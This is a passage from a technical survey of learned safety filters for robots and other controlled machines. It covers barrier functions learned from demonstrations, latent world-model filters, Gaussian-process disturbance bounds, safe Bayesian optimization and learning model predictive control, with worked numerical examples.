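The method needs on the order of (r/ε)^d samples to cover a region of width r at spacing ε, where d is the number of state variables. A region one unit wide with a spacing of 0.01666 has 60 points per axis. That makes 60² = 3,600 samples for two state variables, but 60⁶, or about 47 billion, for six. A vehicle that logged 100 new states every second would take almost 15 years to collect 47 billion samples. With six variables, halving the spacing would multiply the total by 64.

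Robey and colleagues reply that an expert visits only a small part of the possible states, so the region to cover is much smaller than it looks. Covering only that part helps, but it also makes the learned safe set smaller.

Another experiment, in six dimensions, used two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One neural network learned from runs by an automatic controller from 400 random starting points, and another learned from runs by people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. From every starting point tested, both networks kept the aircraft far enough apart. The networks were more cautious than a hand-derived control barrier function, which let the aircraft pass closer to each other.

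The aircraft results are experimental evidence, not a proof. Training a neural network turns the three constraints into penalties, so the optimiser can violate one if that reduces the total loss. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is also NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks, and the simplest upper bound is very loose.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, applied the approach to a car in the driving simulator CARLA. They no longer assume perfect equations or measurements, but they need an upper bound on the error in each. Building a layer around the data is difficult with four state variables, so their algorithm relabels expert states at the edge of the data as unsafe. In the CARLA tests, it relabelled 40% of the safe states.

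Their procedure also relaxes the checking by requiring only that the conditions hold "satisfactorily", and they accept that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. On a test course that supplied no training data, one run ended in a collision even though the controller received the car's exact state. The theorem does not rule out such a collision when its conditions hold only approximately.

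### Guarantees without equations of motion

Many machines have no reliable equations describing their behaviour. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sampled steps, each consisting of a state x, an action and the next state x⁺. The designer specifies which states are allowed, and the method learns both the safe set and its barrier function.

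Their function W has the opposite sign to h, so a state is safe when W is zero or less. In two dimensions, the method joins the sampled states into triangles and makes W a flat facet over each one. At every corner x of a triangle, it requires

W(x⁺) − γW(x) + b·L·c < 0

Here b is the steepest slope of W, and c is the length of the triangle's longest side. L is the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two neighbouring states can be one step later. The factor γ is a non-negative number that the method learns for each triangle. For a corner in the safe set, W(x) is zero or negative, so the next state must land inside the safe set by a margin of at least b·L·c, which covers every other state in the triangle. The guarantee is deterministic, so it holds for all states in the set, not just with high probability.

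The reserve depends on the size of each triangle, so the method needs dense samples only where the condition is hard to satisfy, whereas Robey and colleagues' proof requires them everywhere.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on systems with two state variables. They used 441 sampled steps for a linear system without control inputs and 10,201 for a nonlinear one. For a linear system with a control input, they used 9,261, because they tried 21 actions in each of 441 states. The safe set for this controlled system came close to the largest possible. For the nonlinear system, the learned set was larger than one that a conventional method computed from the system's equations.

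The main remaining assumption is that L, or an upper bound on it, is known. For the linear system, L = 0.58 follows from the equations, but a user without equations would have to estimate it. An estimate that is too low voids the guarantee, and the data may miss the region where the system reacts most sharply, such as the point at which a tyre begins to slide. A higher L also requires a larger reserve. The nonlinear system, with L = 4.05, needed more than twice the reserve of the linear one, relative to the slope of W, even though its grid was three times finer.

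The method has two further limits. It can certify a set only if, at every point on the boundary, some action moves the system strictly back inside. The falling drone's safe set fails this condition because full thrust on the boundary only keeps the drone there, so the method could at best certify a smaller set. Joining points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, also becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions, although recent algorithms can handle up to 17.

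### Wrong labels and changing labels

All these methods assume that the data are separable, and labelling errors can violate that assumption. With the margins from the planar example and a slope limit of 6, a safe and an unsafe sample less than 0.067 apart cannot both satisfy their constraints. A single false "unsafe" label in the middle of a safe region therefore makes the problem unsolvable, unless the buffer exempts all nearby safe samples. The support vector machine, with its infinite penalty, has to classify a region around the false label as unsafe, which leads to false alarms.

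A false "safe" label is more dangerous than a false "unsafe" one. If no correctly labelled unsafe samples lie nearby, nothing in the data contradicts it, and the learned safe set will include the hazard. In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safe and unsafe samples could mix if the LiDAR's distance errors were as large as the offset d. Training with penalties also makes contradictory labels harder to notice, because the optimiser returns a compromise instead of an error message. An engineer discovers this only by checking the constraints at each sample afterwards.

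A label can also be correct in one context and wrong in another. The car 40 metres behind a lorry may be safe on dry asphalt but not on ice. Sometimes only the rules change and the physics stays the same, for example when a robot is allowed to push cardboard boxes along a shelf but not glasses. Most latent safety filters guard against a fixed set of failures. *AnySafe* instead lets a user provide an image of what the robot should avoid. The filter then treats any situation whose latent is similar enough to the image's latent as a failure. To prepare the filter for different user images, training uses images from the whole dataset as possible constraints.

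Adding the context or the rule as an input makes the labels consistent again but adds an axis to the space the samples have to cover. At 60 points per axis, one more input multiplies the number of samples by 60.

### Inputs that leave out what matters

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. They trained one filter on ordinary camera images and another on both ordinary and thermal images, then tested each in 20 trials. The filter trained with thermal images always lifted the pan, while the one trained only on ordinary images failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

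Kim and colleagues estimated that ordinary images remove 22% of the uncertainty about whether a wax state is safe, while thermal images remove 80%. They used this measure because most of the states were safe, so a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many of the unsafe ones. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, with a classifier using ordinary images labelling 87% of the states correctly and one using thermal images labelling 97% correctly.

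They then trained a third filter that received only ordinary images but had to predict the thermal images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than the thermal filter and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not determine how hot the wax was from an ordinary image.

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera image shows a spill once it happens but can't be used to predict it, because a full bottle looks the same as an empty one. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so only once.

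A more cautious alarm threshold can reduce such misses, but it cannot supply the missing information. Kim and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it should let through about 12% of the pours that would spill rice. In 50 further trials with a full bottle, each model let through 14%. But the model with touch allowed 60% of the harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the camera-only model allowed 18%.

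### Information that the encoder discards

Even if the sensors record the danger, the encoder may discard that information when it compresses their readings into a latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but drops the cart's position and speed. Two runs that start with different cart positions and speeds have identical latents and commands throughout. Yet one cart runs off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other runs off the opposite end after 9 seconds.

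No monitor that receives only the latent and the actions can distinguish these runs. Checking the world model's predictions does not help either, because the pole moves exactly as predicted. The researchers prove that a safety certificate is impossible when the discarded quantity

- never leaves a trace in the latent,
- grows on its own, and
- makes the system less safe without limit as it grows.

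If the discarded quantity instead decays, a certificate can still work with a large enough margin. The margin must cover the largest drop in safety among states with the same latent and allow for errors in the latent model.

To see how large these margins become in practice, they trained 60 encoders for the cart, half of them with the extra task of making the cart's position recoverable from the latent. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends, the median variation in safety within a single latent was about 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for those with the extra task. The required margins took up the whole scale for all 29 plain encoders in the comparison, so nothing could be certified, but left part of it for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra task. The latent model's prediction accuracy was no guide to which encoders were better. In the tests, 59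 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the extra task affected what a certificate could cover more than how often the cart failed. These figures are sample estimates from a simple system whose encoders received the true state instead of images.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues measured the same problem with camera images. A planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The images show the block, but its location can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

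Two images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the team grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and refuses every hazard in the data must also refuse these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

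The team compared three designs. In the first, a classifier uses the latent of a world model trained without safety labels. In the second, the world model is trained with the labels. The third trains a separate encoder on the labels without changing the world model. For a fair comparison, they set each filter's threshold so that it would miss about 2% of hazards.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block that the filter let through | Goals reached |
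|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 clusters, it fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, but the separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap. The real filters refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their classifiers can distinguish cases within a cell.

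To test whether each latent retained information about the block, the team made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the world model trained without labels gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It refused the action in 484 pairs and accepted it in the other 116, so it approved 116 collisions. When labels were added to the world model's training, its filter judged 10% of the pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the separate encoder.

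The first filter still met its overall target, missing about 2% of all hazards, but it missed 15% of those caused by the block. An average over all hazards can hide a high miss rate on a type of hazard that the latent does not represent.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, the same as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that it reached fewer than four goals in ten. But with them the ball touched a wall in no more than 1% of runs, compared with 6% for the separate encoder. These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, so they do not establish that a separate encoder is always the best design.

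## Choosing a bound on disturbances

The disturbance bound in a safety proof needs to be wide enough to cover wind, worn motors and model errors, but not so wide that the machine can hardly move.

### A game against the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues treat Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the calculation behind the value V(x), as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller tries to maximize the smallest future margin to failure, and the opponent picks disturbances from the allowed set to minimize it. A controller that avoids failure against this opponent also avoids it under every milder disturbance in the set.

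A computer solves the game backwards in time. It starts with V equal to the present margin g, as if the game were about to end, and then works out how V changes as the game gets longer. In continuous time, V satisfies

min { g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

where f is the rate at which the state changes. The first term prevents V from exceeding the present margin. The second follows V along the path that results when both players choose their best moves. The computation ends when V stops changing.

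When the filter takes over at V = 0, Fisac and colleagues apply the action with the highest worst-case rate of change of V. An action that only stopped V from falling would be enough if the bound were right, but the one they apply gains the most margin in case the bound is wrong.

Suppose a drone is descending at v = 2 metres per second, and full thrust slows it by a = 5 metres per second every second. In still air it needs v²/(2a) = 0.4 metres to stop. If a disturbance can add up to D to its downward acceleration, the worst case is a disturbance of D for as long as the drone brakes. The drone then needs v²/(2(a − D)), which is 0.67 metres for D = 2.

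If the designer assumes a disturbance of 2 but the true value is 3.5, the filter takes over at 0.67 metres when the drone needs 1.33 metres to stop. The filter brakes as hard as it can, but the drone still hits the floor at about 1.4 metres per second.

A larger bound would have prevented this crash, but the height that the filter demands rises steeply as the bound approaches the drone's braking power:

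| Assumed disturbance (m/s²) | Braking power left (m/s²) | Height needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.4 m |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 m |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 m |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 m |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 20 m |
| More than 5 | None | No height is enough |

Fisac and colleagues flew their drones between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres apart. In that space, a bound of 4.5 would forbid descending at 2 metres per second at any height. With a bound above 5, the safe set is empty, because a disturbance that strong could push even a hovering drone to the floor from any height.

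However, the bound does not have to be correct everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the true disturbance stays within the bound at every state where V equals some level c ≥ 0, the safe action can keep the system among the states where V is at least c. Because the state changes continuously, V must reach c before it can drop below it, and at c the safe action can stop it from falling. An error in the bound at lower values of V is therefore harmless if the filter acts at a higher level where the bound is correct, but it is hard to know which level to choose.

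### Learning the bound with a Gaussian process

A designer can estimate the disturbance from flight data instead of guessing one number for all conditions. Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as a fixed but unknown function d(x) of the drone's height and vertical speed. At each moment, they subtract the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration to get a noisy measurement of d at that state.

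A Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate disturbances in states the drone has not visited. It is a probability distribution over functions in which similar states probably have similar disturbances. A kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel Srinivasan and colleagues used for obstacles, determines how quickly this similarity fades as states get further apart.

Suppose that before the flight the disturbance at every state has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², and the drone then measures −0.6 at one state with almost no error. At a nearby state, where the disturbance has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, the estimate becomes −0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 0.3. At a distant state with a correlation of 0.1, the interval runs from about −2.0 to 1.9, nearly as wide as before the measurement.

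Fisac and colleagues use this 95% interval as the disturbance bound:

D(x) = [m(x) − 1.96 s(x), m(x) + 1.96 s(x)]

Here m(x) is the estimated disturbance and s(x) is its standard deviation. The game then uses a different bound at each state, tight where the drone has flown and loose elsewhere.

The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the chance that the bound was right at all of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Neighbouring states have related errors, so the real chance is higher, but still below 95%. The remaining 5% reflects uncertainty about a fixed function rather than new noise at each step, so if the interval is wrong at a state, it is wrong every time the drone returns there.

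### Checking the bound in flight

A drone keeps measuring disturbances after the computer has fixed the bound, and these measurements can show that the bound is wrong. The proof requires the bound to hold along an entire level of V, so ideally the drone would calculate the probability that it does. But the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points at once, so their experiments used a local rule that needed less computation.

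The local rule computes the probability, given all measurements so far, that d lies within the stored bound at the drone's current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter applies the safe action even if V is still positive. For example, suppose the stored 95% interval at some state runs from −2 to 2, and new measurements move the estimate there from 0 to 1.5 without changing its spread. The probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound drops to about 69%, so a filter with a threshold of 80% would apply the safe action.

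This rule guarantees less than the global calculation. It ensures only that, with at least the calculated probability, the safe action will keep V from falling at the present state. A drone could satisfy the rule now and still be heading for a region where the bound is badly wrong.

In the first of three experiments, Fisac and colleagues tested the basic takeover rule without a learned bound or the local check. They assumed a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction and gave control of a drone in mid-air to a learning algorithm whose settings were all zero. The drone fell freely until the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. For a while the filter intervened so often that it slowed the learning, because the algorithm learned little while the filter was flying the drone. The drone never crashed, and after about 40 seconds the algorithm could climb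 by itself. After about 60 seconds it roughly followed the planned path, which dipped to 10 centimetres above the floor.

The second experiment began with the same bound of 1.5 but let the drone learn a new one. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a Gaussian process, spent about 2 seconds recalculating the safe set, and began using the result. This early learned bound was too permissive. It rested on few measurements, and the computer had also fitted the kernel's settings to the same 10 seconds of data.

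The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, so the local rule lowered its confidence and repeatedly kept the drone from descending. A second fit, to the first 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set larger than the original but smaller than the over-permissive one. After that, low confidence did not cause the filter to intervene again. Throughout the flight, the drone stayed within the safe set that the computer eventually settled on, even while its official safe set was too large.

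In the third experiment, the researchers changed the environment by switching on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. They used a lighter, more wind-sensitive drone that followed a slow wave up and down. They assumed a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered the model's ordinary errors. The fan stood on the floor and blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone had to use extra control effort to hold its position against the airflow, and this disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

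Without the local check, the drone flew down into the fan's airflow and struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor, climbed away, and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight. It did not hit the ground, even though the computer never recalculated the safe set. When the planned path returned to low altitude, both drones met the fan again, with the same results.

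Fisac and colleagues show one flight of each kind, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it works. The layout also helped, because the airflow was strongest near the floor, which gave the drone space to detect the mismatch and a calmer region to climb into. It would have had neither if a gust had filled the whole room at once.

### Recalculating the safe set

A new bound is of little use until a computer has recalculated V, which took only 2 seconds for the drone because its model had just two state variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses a ten-variable model of a drone in wind, split into two parts with four variables and one with two. Even so, recalculating V for a new bound took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous solution reduced this to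 22 minutes, and starting on a coarse grid before refining it reduced the time to 2 minutes. In simulated flights, an update took nearly three and a half minutes on average.

The split is exact only if the method can handle every way the parts affect one another. Herbert and colleagues meet that condition by assuming that the drone stays close to a level hover. The wind can also change considerably during a wait of several minutes. In the older scheme that they build on, the drone waits in a smaller set where the previous bound still holds, as the result about levels of V permits.

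Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, avoid storing V. Their filter repeatedly simulates a chosen fallback policy from the present state, with disturbances drawn from the current bound, and records the worst margin along the way. The user can change the bound at any time, whereas a neural network trained for one bound would need retraining. The fallback policy determines how cautious the filter is. Because the simulation covers a limited time, it gives a valid barrier only if the worst moment comes before the simulation ends. The sampling can also miss the most harmful disturbance.

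### The assumption behind the intervals

Fisac and colleagues' 95% figure is correct if the drone's disturbance function is a typical draw from the Gaussian process. But a particular drone's disturbance function is fixed rather than drawn at random, so an interval guaranteed to cover it needs a further assumption.

Researchers have examined that assumption most closely for SafeOpt, the algorithm that tuned the pendulum in Baumann and Schön's experiments. SafeOpt applies the same kind of interval to a different unknown, the performance f(x) of a controller with settings x. A setting is safe if f(x) is above a threshold. The algorithm starts from a setting known to be safe, and tries another one only if the lower end of an interval m(x) ± βs(x), together with a limit on how steeply f can change, implies that it is safe too. One valid choice for the multiplier is

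β = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) )

R is a bound on the size of the noise, λ is the regression's noise variance, K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of tried settings, and δ is the allowed probability of error. The troublesome term is B, an upper limit on the norm of f.

The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is, relative to the kernel. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps with weights αᵢ and centres xᵢ, its squared norm is

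‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single Gaussian bump of height 3 has norm 3. The sum of two bumps of heights 3 and 4, too far apart to overlap, has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Rapid wiggles raise the norm more than gentle slopes do. Computing the norm requires knowing the whole function, but the function is unknown and SafeOpt is used to learn it.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a usable bound on it. An engineer may know how fast a motor's performance can change with its settings, but not the norm of that performance function with respect to a particular kernel. In practice, programmers had replaced β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which removes the guarantee.

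To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first took measurements from only a quarter of the range and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the entire function. On average, the interval missed part of the function in 27% of data sets, but this rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The versions that calculated β from a norm had a permitted error of 1%.

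| Method | Runs with a safety violation, average | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm limit too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Correct norm limit (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm limit too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With the norm limit too low, the average violation rate across functions happened to stay below 1%, but this does not satisfy the guarantee, which should hold for each function separately. An engineer whose machine resembled the worst function would have seen a violation in about one run in seven.

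A very large norm limit is safe but often useless. When the limit was twice the true norm, more than two-thirds of runs could not start, and even with the correct value, 30% could not. Engineers also can't easily tell which values are large, because the norm has no familiar physical meaning.

### Replacing or estimating the norm

The Lipschitz-only method in the table's last row is Fiedler and colleagues' own reply. It decides what is safe using only a Lipschitz constant L, the limit on how steeply f can change, and a limit E on measurement noise. If a trial at x measured y, then at any other setting x′

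f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · (distance from x to x′)

Suppose the threshold is 4, a trial measured 5, the noise is at most E = 0.2, and f changes by at most L = 3 per unit. Then every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 4)/3 ≈ 0.27 units of the one tried is safe. If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so errors in it can slow the search but cannot cause a violation.

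In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the real noise limit. A setting just above the threshold is safe, but measurement noise can make it look unsafe, and an operator might then trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. The larger margin avoids these false alarms.

The zero violations in the table follow from the method's theorem, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the artificial functions and added 10%. An engineer doesn't have access to the real system's function in this way. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the result is trustworthy. Estimating L during operation would not solve the problem, because each trial used for the estimate would already have to be safe.

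*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) tries to learn the norm itself. It starts with the norm of the Gaussian process's estimate m, which is too small at first but approaches the true norm as measurements accumulate, and trains a neural network to predict the final value. To provide a guarantee, it generates many random functions that fit the measurements and requires the norm limit to exceed their average norm by a margin that allows for the limited number of functions. The guarantee assumes that the average norm of such random functions is at least as large as the norm of the real function.

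A later version, in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), ranks the random functions by norm instead of taking an average. It discards a calculated number of those with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as its estimate. The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions, or 1%, well below the permitted 10%. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the balancing controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

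The ranking depends on the assumption that the real function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produced the real function, so in practice their choice of random functions amounts to a prior belief about it. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions that the method generates, so the test may have been easier than one on a real machine. With the settings in the experiments, the guaranteed probability that all trials are safe is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and that guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

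Tokmak and colleagues object to Lipschitz-only methods because L and the noise limit are usually unknown as well, and estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. This is a fair objection when L is estimated from data, but L also has a meaning that an engineer can check against physics, such as how much a motor's output can change per volt. Where such knowledge exists, the Lipschitz-only method is better justified. Otherwise, both approaches rely on assumptions about unknown functions.

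### Limiting the total instead of the peak

A peak limit fits strong, brief disturbances badly. Suppose a gust pushes the drone down at 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second. A peak bound that covers the gust must be at least 10 m/s², twice the drone's braking acceleration. The safe set is then empty, because the game allows the disturbance to stay at its peak forever.

So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, limit the accumulated disturbance instead. They fix a fallback policy and define J(x) as the least total effort with which disturbances could drive the system from x to failure while the fallback is in control:

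J(x) = minimum over d of ∫ ℓ(d) dt

The integral runs until failure, and ℓ determines how much each disturbance adds to the total. If ℓ is the size of the disturbance, the total for the drone is the speed that gusts add. The gust of 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second adds 1 metre per second.

For the braking drone, the smallest total push that causes a crash is a single sudden one at the start, which adds directly to its speed v. At height h this gives J = √(2ah) − v. A drone descending at 2 metres per second can therefore withstand a total push of 1 metre per second if h is at least 3²/(2 × 5) = 0.9 metres. Under a budget, the drone needs an extra half-metre of height to withstand the same gust that left no safe state under a peak limit.

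The filter lets the task controller act while J is greater than the budget, and otherwise applies the fallback. So and colleagues prove that this is safe if J starts at least as large as the budget and the disturbances' total effort stays below the budget. Suppose a failure occurred. J is zero at failure, so there must have been a last moment when it equalled the budget, and the fallback was in control from then on. Causing the failure from there would have taken effort at least equal to the budget, which contradicts the assumption that total effort stays below it.

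In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second crossed a crowd of five faster agents, and an adversary sometimes pushed an agent briefly towards it. Filters with small peak bounds gave too little protection, and those with large ones held the robot back. The budget filter balanced avoiding collisions and finishing better than filters with any of the peak bounds that So and colleagues tried. They also had a four-legged robot walk between waypoints while a small drone turned towards it, although training had assumed that the drone would fly straight. The budget filter again did best, followed by the filter with a peak bound.

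The proof covers the exact J, but the experiments used a neural network's approximation, which has no such guarantee. The budget also has to last for the whole run, so it suits rare, short gusts, while a peak limit is better for weak disturbances that persist. For example, a steady breeze of 0.1 m/s² uses 1 metre per second of the drone's budget every 10 seconds and soon exceeds it, although a peak bound of 2 would easily cover the breeze.

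### Noise without a limit

The game, the Lipschitz-only rule and the disturbance budget all need a hard limit on the disturbance. Many engineering models of turbulence and sensor noise have no such limit. A normal distribution, for example, gives a positive probability to gusts stronger than any given limit. If the safe set is bounded and the controller's power is limited, a large enough disturbance can push the system out of the set from any state inside it.

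A tiny chance per step adds up. Suppose that at every step, whatever happened before, the system has at least a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set. A controller that runs 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps an hour. The chance of leaving within an hour is then at least

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

The probability of leaving the safe set is about 83% over ten hours, and over unlimited time the system is certain to leave. No filter can therefore guarantee that such a system will stay safe forever, only that the probability of leaving within a stated time is at most some δ.

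One way to get such a guarantee is to keep the worst-case game and choose a bound that the noise will probably stay within for the whole period. The chance of exceeding the bound at least once is at most the number of steps times the chance per step. For a 1% risk per hour, the chance per step must be no more than 0.01/180,000, or about one in 18 million. If the noise is normally distributed, the bound is then about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean on the dangerous side.

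If the drone's vertical disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the bound is then about 2.65 m/s², and the drone needs 0.85 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. A bound at the usual 1.96 standard deviations would require only 0.5 metres, but fresh noise would exceed it in the dangerous direction more than once a second on average.

Assuming the worst at every step is still wasteful, because random pushes partly cancel. A different guarantee uses averages. Let h be a function that is non-negative on the safe set, as a control barrier function is, and never greater than M. Suppose the filter can always choose an action for which the expected value of h at the next step is at least q times its present value, with q slightly below 1. Then the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most

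1 − (h(x₀)/M) · q^K

where x₀ is the starting state. The proof follows the quantity M − q^(K−k) · h(x_k), where k counts the steps. It is never negative, does not rise on average while the system is safe, and exceeds M if the system leaves the safe set. By a standard result, Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches M is at most its starting value divided by M.

If q = 1 − 10⁻⁷ and the system starts at the safest state, where h = M, the risk over an hour is at most 1.8%. Starting at h = 0.9M raises this limit to about 12%, so the guarantee depends heavily on the starting state. The guarantee also weakens as K grows.

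Both calculations require a known noise distribution. Conformal prediction can set a limit from past errors without assuming a normal distribution, provided that new errors resemble the old ones.

Data can rarely confirm the very small probabilities involved. If no disturbance exceeds the bound in N independent steps, the chance per step is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Confirming a chance below one in 18 million would therefore take 54 million such steps, or 300 hours of flight at 50 steps per second. Correlated steps would require more flight time, because 50 readings from one second of the same gust give little more information than one reading.

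## Relying on behaviour that was safe before

When nobody can justify a bound on disturbances, a record of success can be used instead. A controller can keep returning to states from which it has completed the task before, and an assessor can trust a monitor because it has worked thousands of times without a failure. Both approaches require the next run to resemble the earlier ones.

### Ending every plan in a familiar state

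A model predictive controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. A short plan can be safe and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car that plans one second ahead could drive at full speed towards a wall two seconds away, because its plan ends before the collision.

The controller that Rosolia and Borrelli designed for repeated jobs avoids such traps because every plan must end in one of the states stored from successful runs. They call these states the sampled safe set, and the method learning model predictive control. On each new run, the controller repeatedly chooses the N actions that minimise

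h(x₀, u₀) + h(x₁, u₁) + … + h(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + Q(x_N)

Here x₀ is the present state and h is the cost of one step. Q(x_N) is the lowest cost of getting from x_N to the goal in any stored run. In a race, h can be 1 for every step before the finish line, so the total cost is the time left to the finish. The plan must follow the model x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and obey constraints such as the edges of the track, and x_N must belong to the sampled safe set.

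The safety proof is a short induction:

1. Every run starts from the same state, so the first N steps of any stored run make a valid plan.
2. Suppose the controller has a valid plan that ends in a stored state s. It carries out the first action and, because the system moves exactly as the model predicts, arrives at the second state of the plan.
3. The rest of the plan is still valid but one step too short. The stored run contains an action that led from s to the next stored state, s′. Adding this action gives a full-length plan that ends in s′.
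4. A valid plan at one step therefore guarantees a valid plan at the next, so the controller never runs out of them and never has to break a constraint.

### Where the proof breaks on a wet road

The second step of the proof fails if the system's dynamics change, because the car no longer arrives where planned. Correcting the model repairs the second step but not the third, because the stored action led from s to s′ under the old dynamics and may lead somewhere else under the new ones.

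Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a speed v of 20 metres per second (72 km/h). With a friction coefficient of μ, its deceleration is at most μg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, so it needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg) to stop. With μ = 0.8, this is 400/15.7, or 25.5 metres. Yesterday the car held its speed until it was 25.5 metres from the obstacle, braked fully and just stopped in time. The state "25.5 metres away at 20 metres per second" was then added to the safe set.

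Today rain has reduced the friction coefficient μ to 0.4, and the car needs 51 metres to stop. If it brakes where it did yesterday, it hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

Correcting the friction value does not prevent the crash if the controller plans only one second ahead. Until the car is 45.5 metres from the obstacle, it can hold its speed for another second and end in a state from yesterday's run. The controller therefore has a valid plan without braking, although the car needed to start braking at 51 metres. Even if the car brakes fully from 45.5 metres, it hits the obstacle at more than 6 metres per second.

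Some stored states remain safe in the rain. For example, if an early, slower run passed the same point at 14 metres per second, the car can still stop from there. But the controller favours stored states with a low remaining cost, and in a race those are the fast ones, which leave no spare braking distance. The sampled safe set also only grows from run to run, so the method never removes a braking point that the rain has made unsafe.

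### What later versions allow to vary

For linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli (2017), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, also admit every weighted average of stored states. If a state lies halfway between two stored ones, the average of their two actions leads halfway between the two next states, so the third step of the proof still works. This makes planning much faster, because the controller no longer has to search a list of separate points. Averaging only works if the region the constraints allow has no holes or inward bends. If one stored run passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average goes straight through it.

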